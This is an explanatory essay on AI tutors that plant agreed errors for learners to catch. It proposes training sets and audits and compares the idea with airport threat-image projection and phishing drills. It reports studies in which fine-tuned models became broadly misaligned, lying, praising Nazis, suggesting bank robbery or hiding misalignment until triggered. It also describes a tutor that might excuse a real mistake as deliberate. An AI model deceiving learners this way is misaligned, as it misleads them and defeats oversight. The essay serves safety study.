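In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues asked five models to write programs, each with exactly one logic error, for 37 beginners' exercises. Two of the researchers then looked at a mixture of programs by students and by Claude Sonnet 4, without being told which was which, and judged who had written each one. They took 83.7% of the model's programs for students' work. It is hard to say how good the imitation was, because the judges may have attributed most programs to students regardless of who wrote them, and the paper doesn't report how often they recognized real students' work.

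The judges even rated the model's errors as more authentic than the students' (4.27 out of 5, compared with 3.78), apparently because the model's errors were tidier. About 68% were faulty conditions or mistakes at a boundary, such as stopping a loop one step early, compared with 37% of students' errors. Students more often made several mistakes at once or chose the wrong approach altogether. Keramati and colleagues describe the model as an "idealized novice." This was partly because their instructions allowed only one error per program. The models' errors also became less like students' errors on the harder exercises.

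Tidy errors suit a planted-error exercise quite well because the tutor can explain each one in a sentence or two. They are worse preparation for checking a classmate's messy program. If the aim is to teach learners to check AI-written code, the designer should collect mistakes that AI models actually make, even if they differ greatly from students' mistakes.

### Training a model on misconceptions

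In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to reproduce misconceptions in algebra. One such misconception is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 3(*x* + 2) becomes 3*x* + 2 instead of 3*x* + 6.

Models that learned a single misconception started getting other kinds of problems wrong too. Adding correct solutions to the training data largely fixed this, even with one correct solution for every four wrong ones. Models that learned ten misconceptions together didn't need the extra solutions. Their accuracy when solving problems properly rose from 93% to 98%, perhaps because the variety of errors helped them distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

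The training took a lot of data. With 80 examples of each misconception, the models could reliably reproduce only one of the ten, and a single class would rarely supply even that many examples. The examples also had to include the wrong working, because models trained only on final answers reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, however many examples they were given. For the decimal lesson, the training data would need to include "because 25 is larger than 7," not just the answer "0.25."

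So a model can learn to make errors on demand and still solve problems correctly. But Liu and colleagues tested only algebra, and training on wrong answers can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

### How bad training can spread

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to requests for help with Python code by writing code with a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

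Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected because they produced interesting behavior. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley's team also trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the users' requests so that they asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as needing examples for a course on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code. The team's explanation was that these requests give the assistant an innocent reason for writing bad code, so the training data no longer suggest that it means harm.

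This matters for planted errors because they too look innocent or malicious depending on context. A training example in which a child asks which decimal is larger and the tutor wrongly answers 0.25 shows a tutor misleading a child. The same answer is part of a game if the child has first agreed to look for mistakes.

Training on wrong answers can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write questions in eight subjects, including mathematics, science and education, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects misaligned it more than training it on insecure code did. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

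Training on subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than training on obviously wrong ones. This is a problem for a tutor, because its planted errors have to be subtle enough for learners to miss. The grading may explain part of the difference, because it excluded absurd answers, and training on obviously wrong data produced more of those.

Schreiber and Goldstein later reproduced the problem in GPT-4o, but training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of the 12 open models they tried, both very large. The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned.

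But small models aren't necessarily safe. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on wrong educational advice, but many misaligned ones afterward. Such advice is closer than insecure code to what a tutor would learn from. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to give people harmful recommendations.

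A tutor's training data would be mostly true, which should help. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed misalignment once about 25% of the health answers it was trained on were wrong, or about 75% of the code. But an internal signal associated with misalignment was already rising at 5%, when the model still passed their tests. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

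Mixing true examples into the training data can also hide the problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A tutor trained on a few planted errors might do well on general tests but give misaligned answers in conversations that resemble its lessons.

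The number of subjects may also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. This is a reason to be cautious about training one tutor to plant errors across the whole curriculum, although agreed exercises differ from bad data.

### Asking for the error in the training data

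The classroom version of the insecure-code data resembles *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add to the training examples an instruction that asks for an unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In one test in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish," the trained model later answered in English but still often used capitals. This is probably because the instruction already leads the model to answer in Spanish, so training does less to make it speak Spanish everywhere.

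The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment caused by training on insecure code in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has started using inoculation to train Claude, after its researchers found that the technique cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in their setting.

Inoculation alone would not make a tutor safe, because it can leave the narrow habit in place. Tan and colleagues found that their inoculated models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was absent. Models trained on the classroom version wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. A tutor trained only on agreed exercises might therefore plant errors in ordinary answers too.

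The broad misalignment can also return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues retested the classroom version with GPT-4.1. The trained model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned preparing materials for a class, even though the user also said the answer would not intentionally contain errors. With GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model. But most conversations with a tutor mention a class or a lesson, so this kind of trigger would be hard to avoid.

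The experiment closest to planted errors trained GPT-4.1 on trivia questions with confident, clearly wrong answers. Each training example included an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. When the standard test questions included the same instruction, 21.6% of the model's answers were misaligned after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% after training on its own.

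Written reasoning also helped. In a similar test with DeepSeek-V3.1, the instruction described the wrong answers as a kind of game. Some of the training examples came from a model that reasoned before answering and wrote notes saying that the user wanted an incorrect answer. The misalignment rate was 3.1% after training on these examples with the notes included, 6.3% with the notes removed, and 18.4% after training on answers written without reasoning.

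None of these experiments tested a tutor that plants errors. The trivia answers never came with a correction, and the researchers discarded any that hinted at being wrong on purpose. The instruction also came from the developer, so the person asking the question hadn't agreed to be given wrong answers. Training on lessons with a few harmless errors, a willing learner and a prompt reveal should be much less likely to teach a model to mislead people. It may be quite safe, but nobody has shown that, and a company that trains a tutor this way would be testing the method on its own product.

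### A training set for the decimal lesson

A company that still wanted to train its tutor would need examples of when to plant errors and when to stop. The four basic situations for the decimal lesson are below.

| Situation | What the learner has said | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed exercise | She wants ten explanations with two mistakes to find | Write exactly two false explanations, let her judge all ten, then reveal and correct both |
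| Ordinary question | She asks whether 0.25 or 0.7 is larger | Answer 0.7 and explain why |
| Sincere question during the exercise | She is confused and needs to know whether the fourth explanation is true | Leave the exercise and tell her truthfully |
| Withdrawal | She wants to stop and do her homework | End the exercise, correct every planted error she has seen, and help with the homework |

The most useful examples would be pairs that differ only in whether the learner has agreed to planted errors. The question about 0.25 and 0.7 should appear both inside and outside an exercise, so that the model can't learn to link the error with decimals. The set should also include a teacher who says she is preparing a class and wants a correct explanation, because mentioning a class brought back misalignment in GPT-4.1. It also needs examples in which a learner asks only "Is that right?" and the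 tutor offers to stop the exercise and tell her. The tutor should make this offer whether the explanation is true or false.

Before each reply, the model should write a short note that the learner doesn't see. For the agreed exercise, it might read: "She agreed to find two errors. Explanation 4 is false, because 0.7 is seven tenths and 0.25 is two and a half tenths." The note keeps the correct answer available for the reveal and records why the false sentence is acceptable. If the model can already do the exercise when prompted, the company should check the model's own replies and train on them, since the trivia experiment had better results with a model's own answers.

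The company could also avoid training the model to produce false sentences. Developers can choose which parts of an example a model learns to imitate. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, trained only on the model's replies, not the users' messages. A tutoring company could exclude the planted sentences in the same way and have a separate component supply them during lessons. The model would then be trained only on the truthful parts of the job, such as correcting errors and letting the learner stop. It would never be rewarded for writing a false sentence, though it might still pick up something from the ones it reads. Nobody seems to have tested this on a tutor.

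## How planted errors could be audited

A company that sells such a tutor can promise that the tutor plants only agreed errors and corrects them all, but a school can't check this by waiting for pupils to complain. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes the same problem with AI models in general, since a user may not recognize that a model has manipulated her. So somebody has to compare what the tutor said with what it was supposed to say.

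There seems to be no recognized standard for auditing planted errors. The procedure below is a proposal that nobody appears to have tried on a tutor.

### Recording the error first

1. The software saves the learner's agreement, including what kinds of errors she accepted, how many, and when the exercise ends.
2. Before she sees a planted error, the software records the exact false sentence, the correction and the time. It immediately sends a copy to the school, so that the company can't change the record later.
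3. The learner marks the statements she thinks are wrong, and the software saves her answers.
4. By a fixed point, such as the end of the session, the tutor shows her every planted error with its correction, including the ones she caught.
5. An auditor from outside the company takes a sample of sessions, looks for false statements in each transcript, and compares them with the record.

The software has to record each planted error before the learner sees it, because otherwise the tutor could pass off a real mistake as deliberate. Suppose a tutor tells a pupil that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and she objects. If the tutor sometimes plants errors, it can reply, "That was deliberate." A language model might say this without any plan to deceive her, because the explanation fits the conversation. If the software writes its record afterward, nobody can show that the excuse is false.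 When the record is made beforehand, an auditor can see that the error isn't in it and that the tutor should have admitted a mistake.

A company could get around the audit by recording every doubtful statement as a planted error. The agreement limits this, because if the company promised to plant two errors, a record of five would break that promise. A company could also leave a deliberate error off the record, and the auditor couldn't tell it from an accident. The audit should therefore count every unrecorded falsehood against the tutor, whatever caused it.

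The auditor also has to look for false statements independently, since checking only the recorded errors would miss every accidental one. Ordinary code can do most of this for lessons on decimals. Someone who knows the subject would have to check history lessons, so the auditor takes a sample.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed-error rate | Planted errors the learner didn't mark before the reveal, divided by all those she saw | Depends on the exercise |
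| Share revealed | Planted errors the tutor corrected on her screen by the fixed point, divided by all those she saw | 100% |
| Planted errors outside agreed exercises | A count | 0 |
| Truthful answers to sincere questions | Sincere questions that got a true answer, divided by all sincere questions | 100% |
| Delayed retention of the false claim | Share of learners who accept the claim weeks later, compared with similar learners who never saw it | No higher than in the comparison group |
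| Trust in later ordinary answers | Share of the tutor's correct and incorrect answers that learners accept, compared with learners who had no planted errors | Correct answers accepted as often, incorrect ones no more often |

A missed-error rate of zero probably means the errors were too easy to find, and a very high rate means learners are getting little practice at catching them. The auditor should report false alarms alongside the missed-error rate. If a learner closes the app before the tutor reveals the planted errors, those errors count as unrevealed, even if the tutor corrects them when she returns the next day.

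Measuring retention requires a comparison group because many pupils already hold the misconception. If 40 of 100 pupils who saw the planted claim about 0.25 still accept it a month later, but so do 45 of 100 similar pupils who never saw it, planting hasn't spread the belief overall. The auditor should also look separately at pupils who compared decimals correctly before the lesson, because an average could hide a few who picked up the mistake from the tutor.

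Trust is harder to measure, partly because more of it isn't always better. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) measured how accurately people could predict whether a language model would answer a particular question correctly. Teaching people where the model tended to fail improved their predictions, but not how well people and model did together on the task. A tutoring company could ask learners for such predictions a week after an exercise. A learner who now expects the tutor to fail on questions it nearly always gets right has become too suspicious.

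### How much of the lesson is true

Suppose a tutor makes 100 statements in an exercise. Ten are planted errors, one is an accidental error and 89 are true. If the learner picks a statement at random, it is true with probability 89%. Once she knows that certain statements are false, she can discard them, so the share of true statements among the rest rises:

before the reveal: 89 / 100 = 89%

after a full reveal: 89 / 90 ≈ 98.9%

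if she finds only seven planted errors and the tutor reveals nothing: 89 / 93 ≈ 95.7%

A tutor that made only the other 90 statements would also have been right 98.9% of the time, so by this measure a full reveal leaves the learner as well off as if the tutor had planted nothing. Without the reveal, she is left with four false statements instead of one. Catching seven out of ten planted errors is optimistic. If she caught only one or two, as learners with the statistics chatbot would have, accuracy without the reveal would be about 90%.

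Revealing the planted errors matters more as tutors improve. If a tutor made no accidental errors, every false statement left in the lesson would be one the company had planted.

This arithmetic assumes that the learner rejects only false statements. If she also rejected five true ones in the case without a reveal, 84 of the 88 statements she kept would be true, or 95.5%. The percentage barely changes even though she has lost five correct explanations. The arithmetic also treats all statements alike, but she probably misses the errors that match her misconceptions, and a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong decimal. Finally, it assumes that she reads and remembers each correction.

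The calculation also doesn't predict whether she will believe the tutor next week. She might know that nearly everything it told her was true and still dislike having been fooled. Two kinds of workplace plant fake items in people's ordinary work, and they offer some evidence on how this affects trust and whether it makes people better at noticing real ones.

### Fictional threats in airport X-rays

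At many airports, the X-ray machine sometimes adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a practice called *threat image projection*. Real threats are so rare that a screener could go years without seeing one, and people miss rare things more often. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use the planted images to make threats appear more often and to give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack.

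The machine has much of what the proposed audit requires. It records each planted image and the screener's response. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, it immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) report in *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message also appears if the screener doesn't respond in time, so even screeners who noticed nothing learn that they missed a planted image.

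In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The machines planted an image in 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew the airport was monitoring them this way. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real items. A screener one standard deviation better on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, roughly the difference between catching 79% and 85% of the items.

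So planted images are a reasonable way to measure who is good at finding threats, but the study doesn't show that they make anyone better at it. Although screeners caught more planted images as the years passed, Buser and colleagues acknowledge that the screeners may simply have come to recognize the pictures.

The share of planted errors a learner misses could understate how many accidental errors she misses. Screeners caught planted images more often than real items, partly because some planted images look artificial. Small samples are also a problem. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 planted images per screener to compare individuals even roughly, and on average more than 200 for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining. If a learner misses three planted errors out of ten, her true rate could plausibly be anything from 7% to 65%. That is too imprecise for a teacher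 to grade a child on, though a company can pool results from a thousand learners to judge an exercise.

The best evidence that planting helps detection comes from a set of laboratory experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Students looked at screens full of letters and reported whether a rare target was present. In one experiment, 32 students searched for a T or an O among similar shapes. They found 68.0% of the targets in ordinary sessions and 75.6% in sessions that also included planted targets, which the screen pointed out after each response. False alarms didn't rise significantly.

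But the benefit was narrow. In another experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, students got no better at finding the other kind. If the same holds for tutors, a learner who practices on planted decimal errors may get better at catching decimal errors but no better at catching a made-up historical date. Becker and colleagues also concluded that planting worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone, so the benefit might fade once the planting stops. They planted one target screen for every three ordinary ones, far more than any airport does.

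An important difference from airport screening is that a learner who misses a planted error believes something false until the tutor corrects it. A screener who misses a fictional gun still correctly believes that the passenger's bag has no gun in it.

Even revealing planted errors promptly could make people careless about any errors that remain. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that screeners who only ever see planted images of threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine indicates that it contains no planted image. A learner who has found both planted errors may likewise stop reading critically and miss accidental ones.

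### Phishing drills at work

A phishing email tries to trick someone into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send fake ones to their own staff. Anyone who clicks lands on a page explaining that the email was a drill and how to spot the next one, but employees who don't click are often told nothing.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of a large Californian healthcare organization. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received about one fake email a month. Four groups saw some form of training if they clicked, and a control group saw only an error message. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference between emails was much larger. Under 2% of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook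 password, and over 30% fell for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

This is partly because few people studied the training. More than half of the sessions on the training page lasted under ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter. A tutor that reveals its errors on a page that learners can close at once would have the same problem. An auditor therefore shouldn't count an error as revealed just because the software sent a correction.

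Other studies are no more encouraging. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, found training ineffective among 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed drills at a university between 2016 and 2020. They estimate that clicking on one fake email and seeing the lesson made a person 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points *more* likely to click on the next. One possible reason is that clicking had no bad consequences. The study wasn't randomized, so it relies on statistical adjustments to separate the effect of the lesson from some people's tendency to click on everything. Lesson pages that urged people to report suspicious emails largely avoided the problem.

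Phishing drills can also cause resentment. Tribune Publishing caused public outrage when, after years of layoffs and pay cuts, it sent its staff fake emails promising bonuses of $5,000 to $10,000. Ryan Wright, a professor who studied phishing tests in a large field experiment, told SHRM, a human-resources association, that the tests can make employees feel betrayed and see cybersecurity as "an agent of harm". But Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees spoke favorably of drills, and CREST, a British research center, cautioned that nobody had directly tested some of the claims about lost trust.

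People seem to find a planned deception more acceptable when they are asked first. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues described a planned phishing drill to 793 people in the UK and asked them to rate how acceptable it would be at their own company, from 1 to 10. Ratings were 0.9 points higher when the employer had obtained employees' consent. They were 3.4 points lower when anyone who clicked would lose their job, but a required training course made no clear difference. The drill was imaginary, so the study can't show how people would have felt after falling for one, but it suggests that a tutor shouldn't lower a pupil's grade for missed errors.

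Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) proposes telling employees when a phishing email is a test. It compares phishing tests to early fire drills, which organizers sometimes presented as real fires and which were more likely to injure people than to save lives later. Google's sample email begins "Hello! I am a Phishing Email" and asks the reader to practice reporting it. This is a marked error, in the terms used for tutors, so employees practice reporting phishing emails but not noticing them.

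Airports reveal everything and phishing drills don't, but that difference doesn't fully explain why airports succeed and the drills fail. The main evidence for planted targets comes from students in a laboratory, while the phishing trials took place in real organizations. Buser and colleagues studied screeners' detection records, not their feelings, so screeners may resent the fictional guns too. A screener's job is also to look for threats, and she meets planted ones constantly, whereas a nurse opening her email is trying to get through her messages. A learner in an agreed exercise is more like the screener, but one who has agreed to a few surprise errors during the term is more like the nurse, who knew that her employer ran drills but not when.

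### Testing the tutor before learners use it

An auditor can test a tutor without waiting for real sessions. *SpecEval*, a project by Stanford researchers, shows how to test whether models follow published rules. The researchers took 118 statements from rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each statement, a language model invented situations that would stress-test the rule and wrote prompts from them. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, and sent them to 16 models. Another model then judged whether each reply complied.

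The project's main test sets a deliberately low bar: a company's model should at least follow the company's own rules, as judged by that same company's model. Anthropic's models passed 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. All of these models are now old. OpenAI later ran its own tests, using a different method and questions chosen to test the rules. Compliance with its Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which still failed roughly one time in eight.

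The judges sometimes applied the rules too literally. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models should respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and general advice, so the judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR. A judge that applied "Do not lie" as literally would fail every planted error, including those the learner asked for. The judge would need the learner's agreement and the record of planted errors as well as the tutor's reply.

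An auditor could cover planted errors by replacing the companies' broad rules with specific ones, such as "The tutor corrects every planted error before the exercise ends." A language model would then play the learners and teachers described for the training set, as well as learners who refuse an exercise. These tests need whole conversations, which *SpecEval* leaves to future work, and some conversations should resume the next day.

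Ordinary code could do much of the judging by counting the planted errors and checking that each recorded correction reached the screen. A model would judge only what code can't, such as whether a question was sincere, and people would check a sample of its decisions. The judging model should preferably come from a different company than the tutor's model, because a model that gives a false "yes" when tutoring may also approve one when judging.

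A tutor that passes such a test could still plant errors on rare occasions. If it plants none in 300 ordinary conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. At a million conversations a month, that would allow up to 10,000 with an error nobody agreed to. The auditor should therefore run many thousands of simulated conversations, which is cheap, and repeat them whenever the company changes the model or its instructions. Only a trial with real learners can measure how many errors a nine-year-old misses, what she still believes a month later, and whether she trusts the tutor afterward.
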